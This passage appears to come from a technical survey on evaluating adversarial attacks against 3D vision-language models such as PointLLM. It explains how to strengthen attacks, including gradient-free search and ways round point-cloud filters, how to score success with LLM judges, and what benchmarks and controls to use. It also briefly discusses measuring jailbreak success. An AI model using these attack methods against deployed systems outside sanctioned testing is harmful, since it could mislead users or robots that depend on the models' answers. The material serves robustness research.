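$$x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,x_{\text{tar}}$$

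A search over $s$ finds a cloud close to the mug that still makes the model answer "chair". The attack can then keep moving the cloud towards the mug and reject any step that changes the answer, much like the image attack that defeated the group of disagreeing networks. The ordinary attack was too weak if many of these searches end within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 on objects where it failed. If they nearly always stop while the object still looks like a chair, the result would support Liu and Cheung's explanation.

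An evaluator can test an attack's optimiser by planting an adversarial example for it to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep the network's feature extractor but replace its last layer with one that gives a different answer at chosen points on the edge of the perturbation budget, so every input has at least one adversarial example. An attack must succeed at least 95% of the time to pass, and the original attacks from 11 of 13 published evaluations failed. One succeeded only 4% of the time because some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

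For PointLLM, the evaluator could move the mug's points by a random displacement $\delta^*$ within the budget and record the resulting point tokens. The attack would start from the original mug and try to reproduce those tokens by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta^*),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

This loss can reach zero, because $\delta=\delta^*$ is a solution. An attack that does little better than random displacements of the same size can't be trusted to find a chair. Zimmermann and colleagues also compare each attack with random search, because the test is too easy if random search readily finds the planted target. An attack that passes may still fail to reach more distant targets.

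A gradient-free search such as SPSA could look directly for a perturbation that produces the target caption. Each random draw needs two forward passes to compute the caption loss, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. The search is difficult because PointLLM's input has 24,576 coordinates, and Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000 queries. Moving groups of neighbouring points together would reduce the number of coordinates. *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022) describes another shortcut, which uses a second model to find the most sensitive points before querying the target. If SPSA reaches targets that the gradient attack misses, gradient masking probably caused the misses. If both fail, the search may have been too hard.

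Soft grouping tests the effect of the neighbour lists more directly. The forward pass uses PointLLM's real patches. On the backward pass, the attack also considers points just outside each patch and gives point $i$ a weight in patch $j$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big((\|x_i-c_j\|^2-r_j^2)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $c_j$ is the patch's centre, $r_j$ is the distance from the centre to the patch's farthest point, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the weight falls. A point on the edge has a weight of one half, and the weight rises as the point moves inwards. Pooling the encoder's features with these weights provides a gradient for points joining or leaving the patch. This form of BPDA doesn't cover changes in which points become centres, so the evaluator could also average gradients over small random displacements that lead to different centres.

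The easiest way to strengthen an attack is to add steps and restarts. Liu and Cheung's pseudocode uses a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps per round, and the paper describes no restarts. If the code takes plain gradient steps, as the pseudocode does, a coordinate with a steady gradient of 0.1 moves only 0.1 in a round. Turning a mug into a chair could take movements of 1 or more. The evaluator should try larger steps, double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and use about ten random starting points. Plotting the loss would also help. If the loss is still falling at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it jumps up and down, that suggests a problem with the gradients.

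The decisive comparison must use a fixed attack budget, because no useful model can resist an attacker who may replace the whole object. Liu and Cheung's claim of resistance would be much more convincing if the copied targets succeeded on most objects, the attack passed the planted test, and targeted success at a limit of 0.1 stayed near 20% even with soft grouping, gradient-free search and many restarts.

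## How should success be measured when the model answers in free text?

The two main measures are the attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy. ASR is the share of attacked objects on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all objects that the model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried on each. Both require deciding whether a free-text answer is correct, for example whether "a small ceramic cup" counts for a mug. Researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to decide. The judge works well if it has a reliable reference answer and can fail badly if it doesn't.

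### Which objects and attempts to count

Liu and Cheung attacked only objects that the model had first recognised, so for untargeted attacks

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{objects answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{objects answered correctly before the attack}}$$

Without this condition, objects that the model never recognised would count as successes. With it, however, the ASR doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. Suppose one model recognises 90% of clean objects and another recognises 50%, and an attack has an ASR of 85% on both. Under attack, they still recognise 13.5% and 7.5% of all objects. An evaluation should therefore report the clean accuracy and the number of objects attacked, both of which Liu and Cheung's tables leave out. For a targeted attack, the evaluator should also exclude objects for which the model already gives the target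 answer.

The evaluator should run the unaltered point clouds twice, because a model that samples its words at random may identify a mug correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testing random noise within the same budget shows how much of the damage occurs without optimisation. If noise alone causes wrong answers on 30% of objects, an ASR of 40% is a weak result. Sun and colleagues included noise in their tests of answer length, but Liu and Cheung's tables do not include it.

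The number of attempts matters just as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. One method had an ASR of 89% and another 31%, but the first used the best of 392 answers to each request and the second used a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a $1-0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$ chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An attack on PointLLM that keeps the best of 20 altered clouds should likewise be compared with a baseline that keeps the best of 20 randomly altered ones.

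### The worst case for each object

Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on a defended model:

| Object | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Chair | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Lamp | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The average over the attacks is 67%, and so is the accuracy under the best single attack. But an attacker can choose a different attack for each object and fool the model every time. Robust accuracy reflects this:

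$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in A}\, r_{i,a}$$

Here $r_{i,a}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly on object $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The set $A$ includes the unaltered cloud, so an object that the model or its defence gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong.

Taking the worst case also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one of 20 correct answers is $1-0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$. A model that no attack had fooled would then appear to have a robust accuracy of about 67%. Human reviewers can prevent this by checking the answers the judge marked wrong, stopping at the first real failure for each object.

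### GPT-4 as the judge

Xu and colleagues introduced both tests that Liu and Cheung use. In the classification test, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a reference and decides whether both name the same type of object. Xu and colleagues chose GPT-4 for open-ended answers because the cheaper ChatGPT more often failed to recognise synonyms. In a test of an untargeted attack, every missed synonym counts as a success for the attacker.

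The caption score, which gives partial credit for near matches, doesn't use its full range in practice. Both models scored below 50 even without an attack, because a correct caption can leave out details that the human writer mentioned. Captions of unrelated objects scored about 4. On a scale where 4 is 0% and each model's score without an attack is 100%, PointLLM scored about 53% under the vision attack and GPT4Point about 13%.

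The score also ignores invented details. Liu and Cheung's prompt asks only about details in the human caption, so a model that correctly describes a blue mug and adds that it contains a clock loses nothing. For their human evaluation, Xu and colleagues had people count correct and invented details separately. *Projector Is All You Train* automates this by giving the judge rendered pictures of the object, and computes

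$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct details}}{\text{correct details} + \text{invented details}}$$

A caption with three correct details and one invented detail has a precision of 75%. A model that says almost nothing can still have high precision, so an evaluator should report precision alongside the score for matched details.

Results from different judges aren't directly comparable. *CapProbe* (2026) tested three judges on image captions, and *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) tested two on video captions. Changing the judge shifted the scores in both studies but left the ranking of the captioning models the same or nearly so. This is reassuring for comparisons under one judge, but an absolute score, such as an ASR of 85%, could change with the judge. The name "GPT-4" also covers several model versions, some of which may be unavailable to later researchers. *Projector Is All You Train* gives the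 exact names of its three judges and averages their scores. *PointLLM-R* (2026) also gives each judge's individual score, so readers can see how much the judges disagree.

### How reliable are judge models?

Judges are most reliable when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer. The far larger DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference but 0.72 without it.

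Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found the same pattern for 4,530 answers about solar cells. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of answers correctly when it had a reference and 84.9% when it did not. When it regraded 300 answers with the reference, 99.7% of its verdicts stayed the same. The small Qwen3-8B was less reliable even with the reference, accepting 17.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 7.3% of correct ones.

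Objects in ModelNet40 and Objaverse come with labels or captions, so a judge can usually compare a 3D VLM's answer with a reference. But deciding whether "pot" and "vase" name the same object is harder than checking whether two numbers match within a set tolerance. In *Taming the Untamed* (2025), people checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 92.6% overall, but with a smaller share of those on caption similarity.

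Scores out of 100 are less trustworthy than yes-or-no verdicts. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven current models with the teaching assistants who graded the same student projects. Depending on the model, the marks differed from the assistants' by 14 to 48 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, differed most. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that when judges graded the same answers twice, they changed verdicts such as "partial match" far more often than verdicts of right or wrong. The category test should therefore be the main measure, and the caption score should supplement it.

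The evidence is worst for judges that decide whether an answer is harmful, usually without a reference answer to compare it with. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. For every 100 answers that people called harmful, a specialised classifier flagged about 117, while the weakest general-purpose judge flagged about 7. The same attack could therefore look highly effective or almost useless, depending on the judge. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the judges' verdicts 39 to 88% of the time.

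*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models and finds that the judges perform close to chance. Combining several judges didn't help much, since they were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which leaves out most obvious refusals and makes the task harder than usual. Even so, evaluators testing whether a point cloud can trigger harmful text should have people confirm the attacks that a judge counts as successful.

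### How to check and correct a judge

An evaluator can check without human labels whether the judge accepts answers known to be right and rejects answers known to be wrong. *SanSi* (2026) reports that its judge accepted all 9,144 answers that exactly matched the reference and rejected all 499 that had been moved to a different question. For PointLLM, the evaluator could test whether the judge accepts the correct category name and rejects a good caption of another object. A judge that fails either check is unusable, but one that passes may still be wrong about ambiguous objects, such as a vase that looks like a pot.

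Two people should therefore label a random sample of answers independently, without knowing which come from attacked point clouds. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two human graders agreed on 92.7% of the answers that both felt able to judge. They also disagreed on answers in which the model said it had found nothing relevant but happened to include the reference answer in its general advice. Attacks that lengthen answers could cause the same problem, because a rambling caption may mention a mug among ten other things. Researchers should write instructions for such cases before grading begins.

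The sample should cover each model, with and without the defence. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

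In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%, if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second. A filter that makes PointLLM's captions vaguer could change the judge's error rates in the same way, making the model seem more or less robust than before even if its robustness hasn't changed.

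The evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{measured}} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

A wrong answer is a success for the attacker, so the error rates that Han and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B as a judge give a TPR of 83.0% and an FPR of 7.3%. At those rates, a measured ASR of 80% would mean a true rate of about 96%, and the model would look far more robust than it was.

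*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in this correction. With human labels for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin in this example would be roughly 9 percentage points. It would be about 3 points if the judge erred 3% of the time in each direction and the true rate were 80%. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns against correcting one model's results with judge error rates measured on another model's answers. In his test on biology questions, the judges graded one model much more accurately than the other, and applying the same correction to both reversed which model came out ahead.

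### Why one ratio can't rank models

Liu and Cheung also use their ratio of caption-score change to curvature deviation to compare models. For the vision attack on PointLLM, the ratio is

$$\Gamma = \left|\frac{46.6-26.4}{2.41}\right| \approx 8.4$$

The ratio for GPT4Point is 19.9, from which they conclude that GPT4Point is more vulnerable.

The score starts near 47 and can't fall much below 4, so it has to level off as distortion grows. The ratio $\Gamma$ is therefore not a fair summary, as it would be if the score fell in a straight line. Suppose an attack lowers the score by 20 points at a deviation of 1 and by 36 points at a deviation of 4. $\Gamma$ is then 20 at the smaller deviation and 9 at the larger one, even though the larger change does more damage to the same model. Similarly, a model that lost only 5 points at a deviation of 0.25 would have a ratio of 20 and rank as slightly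 more vulnerable than GPT4Point, which lost 38.5 points.

Liu and Cheung's conclusion about GPT4Point still holds, because their supplement plots caption score against curvature deviation, and GPT4Point does worse at comparable deviations. The plots also show details that the ratios omit. On GPT4Point, the caption attack does more damage at small deviations and the vision attack does more at larger ones. For targeted attacks on PointLLM, the caption attack has the better ratio, but the two attacks' curves are similar.

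An evaluation should therefore plot success against the perturbation budget, for example at $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, with a second curve for random noise. The evaluator should run a separate attack at each limit and count any success at a smaller limit as a success at larger ones, so the attack curve can never fall. If an attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, the evaluator can record the size of that change for each object and plot the share of objects fooled by changes below each size.

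### Tokens, seconds and joules

Attacks that lengthen answers need several measures because they affect people in different ways. A customer may pay by the token, while a robot's user has to wait longer and the robot's battery loses energy. Comparing the measures can also reveal errors, since energy divided by time should give a plausible average power. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for PointLLM on ModelNet40, with average power and energy per token calculated from them. NICGSlowDown is an older attack on image captioning that they adapted to point clouds.

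| Input | Tokens | Seconds | Joules | Watts | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.8 | 0.65 | 52.5 | 81 | 3.6 |
| Inflate3D | 45.9 | 1.88 | 139.3 | 74 | 3.0 |
| Inflate3D, then SOR | 24.3 | 0.66 | 150.2 | 228 | 6.2 |
| NICGSlowDown | 18.2 | 0.95 | 19.8 | 21 | 1.1 |

SOR roughly halves the length of the attacked answers and brings the response time back to normal, but the measured energy rises from 139 to 150 joules. Token count and energy therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the filter helps. The energy figure is doubtful, though, because it implies about three times the normal power, as do the figures for the other filtered runs.

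One possible explanation is that the energy measurement included SOR filtering but the time measurement didn't. At a normal power of about 75 watts, the extra energy would then be about 1.3 seconds of filtering on ModelNet40 and 3.2 seconds on Objaverse. But both datasets have 8,192 points per object, so the filter should take about the same time on each. The result for NICGSlowDown is also suspicious, since answers became longer and took more time to generate, but generating them used less than half the energy.

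All runs should use the same hardware, numeric format and number of simultaneous requests, with no other work on the processor. The evaluator should start and stop the clock and the energy meter together, and measure the filter separately from the model. For Inflate3D, the report should give the median, the 95th percentile and the share of answers that reach the length limit as well as averages, because a few answers become extremely long.

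### How many objects are enough?

With $k$ successes on $n$ objects, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\tilde p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+3.84}}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{k+1.92}{n+3.84}$$

Lee and colleagues use the same adjustment for the share of answers that a judge accepts. The adjustment works better than the textbook formula when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. The table gives the intervals for 100 objects (as in the tests of Inflate3D), 128 objects (PointDP's adaptive tests) and 2,468 objects (ModelNet40's test set).

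| Objects | Measured 0% | Measured 50% | Measured 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–4.4% | 40.4–59.6% | 76.6–90.8% |
| 128 | 0–3.5% | 41.5–58.5% | 77.7–90.2% |
| 2,468 | 0–0.2% | 48.0–52.0% | 83.5–86.4% |

Liu and Cheung attacked only the objects that the model had recognised, so their intervals are wider than the last row indicates. If PointLLM recognised half of ModelNet40, the margin at a rate of 85% would be about 2 percentage points instead of 1.4.

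The cost of judging has kept many samples small. Xu and colleagues used 200 Objaverse objects, and *4DPC²hat* (2026), a paper on moving point clouds, had GPT-4 judge only 200 of 4,000 objects because of the price. With 200 objects, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Small models can now judge well whether an answer matches a reference, so evaluators may no longer need to keep samples this small.

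Testing the same objects with and without a defence makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a filter lowers an attack's success from 80 to 70 of 100 objects. If the two results came from separate groups of 100 objects, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of error of about 12, so the filter might have no effect. If they came from the same 100 objects, and the filter stopped the attack on 12 but made it succeed on 2 others, the margin would be about 7 points, which makes an improvement likely. These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of objects, and a better attack could still succeed more often on the same objects.

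### What the defence costs

Clean accuracy matters because most users aren't attackers. Suppose a model gets 90% of objects right without an attack and 10% under attack, and a defence changes these figures to 80% and 40%. If a share $s$ of all point clouds are attacks, overall accuracy is $0.9-0.8s$ without the defence and $0.8-0.4s$ with it. The defence therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of the clouds are attacks. It may still be worthwhile for a robot that could injure someone after a single wrong answer chosen by an attacker, but the defence's developers should state the loss of clean accuracy. For captions, they should report both the score for matched details and the share of invented ones, since a filtered object's caption might still name the right category but omit a detail such as a handle.

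The delay also affects every user. Sun and colleagues appear to have published the only response times for 3D VLMs behind filters, but their table covers only attacked clouds and doesn't separate the filter's time from the model's. On Objaverse, SOR cut the average response to an attacked cloud from 5.65 to 1.54 seconds. If the filter took 0.1 seconds and didn't change the answers to clean clouds, it would save time overall once about 2.4% of requests were attacks. For a purifier that saved as much but took one second, attacks would have to make up about 24% of requests.

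## Which models, data and benchmarks would support a general claim?

No current benchmark supports a general claim about the security of 3D VLMs. The published attacks cover a few models that describe single objects. Most of these models use the same type of encoder, and the test objects are mostly clean digital shapes. A broader claim would need real scans, models that process points in different ways, and questions that a model can't answer without the point cloud. The last condition matters because on SQA3D, a popular set of questions about rooms, one model did almost as well after training on text alone as with the 3D scans.

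### The data behind the current results

Both studies of 3D VLMs mainly used single objects from ModelNet40 and Objaverse. Only Inflate3D tested scanned rooms, using ScanQA. Liu and Cheung took their Objaverse captions from the Cap3D dataset.

PointLLM and GPT4Point were both trained on Objaverse, and Liu and Cheung don't say whether the training data excluded their 3,000 test objects. Models usually fit their training examples more closely, so an overlap could make them look more accurate and harder to fool than they would be on new objects. The results don't show whether this happened, because PointLLM failed more often on Objaverse than on ModelNet40 under the vision attack but less often under the caption attack. The safest test would use objects modelled or scanned after the training data was collected.

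Another limitation of ModelNet40 is that its point clouds come from complete digital surfaces. A real scan of a mug contains noise, misses the far side and may include part of the desk. *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (Luo, Qu and Gao, 2024) measures how much this difference affects encoders that recognise an object by comparing its features with those of category names. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 and on three versions of ScanObjectNN's real scans. The hardest version also shifts, rotates and rescales the region cut out around each object.

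| Encoder | ModelNet40 | Scans, object only | Scans with background | Hardest scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULIP | 60.4% | 49.9% | 44.2% | 27.2% |
| ReCon | 61.7% | 43.7% | 38.6% | 28.6% |
| Luo and colleagues' | 69.0% | 52.7% | 48.7% | 39.8% |

Accuracy is 29 to 33 percentage points lower on the hardest ScanObjectNN scans than on ModelNet40, even though ScanObjectNN has only 15 categories, which should make guessing easier. An evaluator who attacks only the objects that a model recognises would test fewer than half of these scans, and probably the easiest ones.

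A model can receive the same room in several forms. *SpatialLM* (2025) describes a model that turns point clouds of rooms into structured layouts, and tests it on point clouds from generated 3D scenes, hand-held video, an iPhone's laser scanner and synthetic surfaces. Its conclusion that the model handles all four sources is based on example pictures, but these sources would make a useful attack test.

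### Choosing models that differ

PointLLM and GPT4Point both use the Point-BERT encoder, so a weakness in how it groups points would affect both. Testing the two therefore gives less independent evidence than testing two models with different encoders. They may also share a weakness from training. PointLLM uses an encoder trained to match CLIP's features, and Luo and colleagues say that this kind of direct alignment doesn't improve robustness.

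Evaluators could use MiniGPT-3D to isolate the encoder's role. *On the Efficacy of Self-Supervised Point Cloud Encoders* (2026) reports results for versions of this model with different encoders, including one that started from random weights. That version scored 52.5% on an open-vocabulary classification test, compared with 59.0% for the version with the best self-supervised encoder. An evaluator could compute an attack on one version and try it on the others. If it transferred to all of them, a shared encoder couldn't be the explanation. The comparison wouldn't work on ModelNet40, where the versions with self-supervised encoders recognised only 13 to 18% of objects.

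A varied set of targets could include the following:

| Model | How it processes points | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | Point-BERT encoder | Comparison with published attacks |
| GreenPLM | A different encoder and language model | A check on weaknesses specific to PointLLM's parts |
| MiniGPT-3D versions | Several encoders in otherwise similar systems | The effect of the encoder |
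| SAGE or PointTool | No pretrained encoder | A check on newer designs |
| LL3DA | One encoder for the whole room | Rooms, probably with usable gradients |
| Chat-Scene | Separate features for each detected object | Rooms, without an ordinary gradient path |

Chen and colleagues found that using tools improved PointTool's accuracy by 15.3 points on questions needing two tool calls, but by only 4.4 points on those needing five, because errors accumulated. An attacker who corrupted the first measurement might therefore spoil every later step.

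### What the benchmark for classifiers offers

Classifiers have had a common benchmark since 2023. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues ran eleven attacks on eight networks, using ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. An attack could add 100 points, delete 200, or move points within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.16. The SRS and SOR defences had the same settings as in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

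The attackers knew neither the victim's weights nor its defence, and computed every attack on a separately trained PointNet. The benchmark therefore measures how well static attacks transfer. The table shows accuracy under these attacks. "Hybrid training" is adversarial training with added, deleted and moved points, and the combined defence adds SOR and the surface-rebuilding network from IF-Defense.

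| Defence | Average over eleven attacks | Average under PGD | Worst result for any classifier and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| SOR | 75.2% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% | 40.3% | 28.6% |
| Hybrid training | 79.4% | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| Combined | 83.5% | 73.9% | 70.1% |

The leaderboard ranks defences by the first column, which makes SOR look useful even though it barely helps against PGD. The combined defence does much better, but its training included PGD, and no attacker tried to get around its filter.

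The entry for hybrid training also needs checking. On four of the eight classifiers, its accuracy under the KNN and AdvPC attacks matches that of IF-Defense to two decimal places. Eight such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so some results may be in the wrong rows.

Ji and colleagues found that attacks on point clouds transfer poorly, especially the subtle ones. A C&W attack lowered the average accuracy of the undefended classifiers only from 89.1% to 87.8%, although Zhou and colleagues had almost completely defeated PointNet by attacking it directly with the same type of attack. Ji and colleagues also found that classifiers with more elaborate ways of grouping points were more robust. This may partly reflect how much those networks differ from PointNet, which doesn't group points at all.

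Later studies, such as those by Chen, Li and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues, kept parts of this set-up, but their comparisons of defences still used static attacks or covered only a few filters.

There appears to be no standard attack suite or leaderboard for 3D VLMs. The nearest equivalent is Liu and Cheung's work, which they call an initial baseline. They supplied their code with the paper.

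### Robustness to bad scans is a different property

A corruption benchmark measures how a model copes with changes that occur without an attacker, such as noise or missing surfaces. If $r(x')$ is 1 when the answer for cloud $x'$ is right and 0 otherwise, the two kinds of robustness for one object are

$$\text{corruption: } \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim C(x)}[r(x')] \qquad \text{attack: } \min_{x' \in B(x)} r(x')$$

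where $C(x)$ is the distribution of natural changes and $B(x)$ the set of changes within the attacker's budget. Suppose a model recognises the mug in 99.9% of noisy scans. It scores 99.9% for corruption but 0 for attack if the attacker can find one of the remaining scans within the budget. The reverse can also happen. A model might withstand every movement of up to 0.02 and still fail when half the mug is missing.

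For classifiers, Ji and colleagues point to ModelNet-C, which applies simulated occlusion, scaling and rotation to ModelNet40's test objects. For language models, one of the few measurements comes from *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces UNICORNS, a benchmark of 11,387 questions about scanned rooms, and tests models on full scans and on only the points visible to a virtual camera. Their best model's overall score fell from 77.2% on full scans to 55.2% on the visible points.

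The expected answers had been updated to match the partial view, so the model could still have been correct by answering that an object wasn't visible. The 22-point drop is therefore a real failure to cope with missing data, but it isn't an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

### Do the models use the point cloud at all?

A model that ignores the point cloud can't be fooled by changing it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about rooms correctly, but gets 60 of them from the wording alone. If an attack makes 85% of the other 40 answers wrong, its measured success rate across all 100 questions is only 34%.

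Guessable questions can inflate a defence's results in the same way. A filter that replaced every room with the same empty box would stop all attacks on the point cloud, and the model would still answer those questions correctly.

In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can guess by training "blind" versions of two room models, LEO and Chat-Scene, on questions and answers without 3D input. The table shows accuracy on two standard question sets and on Real-3DQA, a filtered version of SQA3D.

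| Model | Questions | With 3D input | Blind version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | ScanQA | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| LEO | SQA3D | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Chat-Scene | SQA3D | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| LEO | Real-3DQA | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| Chat-Scene | Real-3DQA | 22.1% | 14.4% |

Many questions can be answered from their wording alone. In an indoor scene, for example, the black rectangular object on the wall is nearly always a television. To build Real-3DQA, Ma and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly both with and without 3D input, then those that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. LEO was one of the three models, so part of its fall in accuracy comes from removing many questions it had answered correctly. But the accuracy of GPT4Scene, which wasn't one of the three, also fell from 63.3% to 36.9%.

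Training can make models rely more on the scene. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight in training to answers that were hard to guess, LEO's accuracy on Real-3DQA rose from 19.1% to 29.3%. Such a model might have a higher attack success rate than the original simply because more of its answers depend on the points. An evaluator who compared only attack success rates would then wrongly prefer the original, which guesses more.

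Some UNICORNS questions require the scene. Three versions of the SceneCOT model scored 69 to 75% on the difficult UNICORNS questions with the full scan and about 33% with text alone. These questions include ambiguous references and false assumptions, so a model without the scan can sometimes pass by asking for clarification or rejecting the premise.

Text shortcuts probably matter less for the main results on single objects. "What is this?" contains no clue that the object is a mug, and the high success rates of untargeted attacks show that PointLLM's answers depend on the points. But some questions about objects can be answered from a single picture, and these don't test whether an attack can hide details on the object's other side. Jin, He and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o one picture of each object. It scored 58.1 on 3D MM-Vet, a set of questions about objects,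 while the best 3D model scored 43.2.

Jin and colleagues recommend complex shapes and questions that can't be answered from common sense. One of the Objaverse captions they reproduce describes a teapot with three spouts. Asking how many spouts it has would be a better test than asking what it is, because a model that relied on common sense would probably answer "one".

### Blank and swapped point clouds

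The simplest control is to ask the model the same question without the point cloud. Some models may not run without one, so the evaluator can use a blank cloud, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Putting every point at the origin can make normalisation divide by zero and crash the loading code. A blank cloud is unlike anything in the training data, so the answer may change only because the input is unfamiliar.

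Swapping in the point cloud of another room avoids this problem because the model still receives an ordinary input. In *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same questions with the correct room and with a random other room. Between 26 and 74% of the answers stayed the same, depending on the type of question. LL3DA repeated its answer to 74% of questions about size and 63% of those about colour, but 33% of those about direction.

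Peng and colleagues count every repeated answer as a hallucination, which is too strict. If both rooms contain a brown chair, for example, "brown" is right both times. The evaluator should choose a swapped room in which the correct answer is different or the question no longer makes sense.

For an attack test, the evaluator could keep only questions that meet two conditions:

$$M(q,x)=a \quad\text{and}\quad M(q,x')\neq a \text{ for several swapped clouds } x'$$

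Here $M(q,x)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ about cloud $x$, and $a$ is the correct answer. The report should give the success rate on these questions and the share of all questions they make up. It should also give results on the full set, since users will ask guessable questions too.

A model should change its answer when the scene really changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing keyboards from a room or moving a lamp below a table while keeping the question fixed. Adding a few such edits to an attack test would show whether a defence preserves the old answer by erasing real differences between scenes.

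### How to test models for whole rooms

Models like Chat-Scene and LEO give the language model separate features for each object, and gradients don't reach the raw points. The usual gradient-based attack therefore fails, but this doesn't make the answers any safer. Nobody has shown that these models withstand an attacker who uses another method.

Developers often compute the object features once and store them, which could make such a test meaningless. If the evaluator changes the points but the model still uses the stored features, the attack never reaches the language model and its success rate will be zero. The evaluator therefore needs to rerun segmentation and feature extraction on every altered room. A quick way to check that this is working is to swap in a scan of a completely different room and see whether the model's input features change.

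LL3DA may be the best model to test first. Peng and colleagues describe it as using a single scene encoder pretrained to detect objects, so an evaluator can probably trace gradients back to the input points.

An attack on Chat-Scene or LEO could use a surrogate gradient that treats the division of the scene into objects as fixed. The attack would compute gradients through the networks that describe each object, move the points, and rerun the full system every few steps to update the division. The fixed mask used against SOR relies on the same idea. These gradients don't capture how moving a few points could merge a chair with the table or make the chair disappear, so a separate attack should target the segmentation network.

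A gradient-free search can attack the whole system at once. An evaluator who has the weights can read the probability of the correct answer after each trial, which is much more information than Liu and Hu's attackers got from a box. The search could use SPSA and move groups of neighbouring points together. If one run of the full system takes ten seconds, 5,000 trials on one room take about 14 hours. This makes attacks on a handful of rooms feasible, but a test on hundreds would need many processors or a planted object that works across rooms.

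The choice of questions also matters. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, hid the features of the objects each question was about, and LEO's accuracy on ScanQA fell only from 29.5% to 26.5%. Some information about those objects may have survived, because LEO lets the features of different objects influence one another. But if hiding a chair doesn't change the answer to a question about it, that question is a poor test of an attack on the chair. An attack could still change the answer, because altered features can mislead a model more than missing ones.

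Room models also make many mistakes without an attacker. When Peng and colleagues asked LL3DA to describe rooms, only 36% of the objects it named matched objects in the scene. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT4Scene and Chat-Scene correctly answered that there was no unicorn on a table, but both answered "white" when asked what colour the unicorn was. Evaluators testing an attack that makes a model mention missing objects need to compare the results with how often the model does this without the attack.

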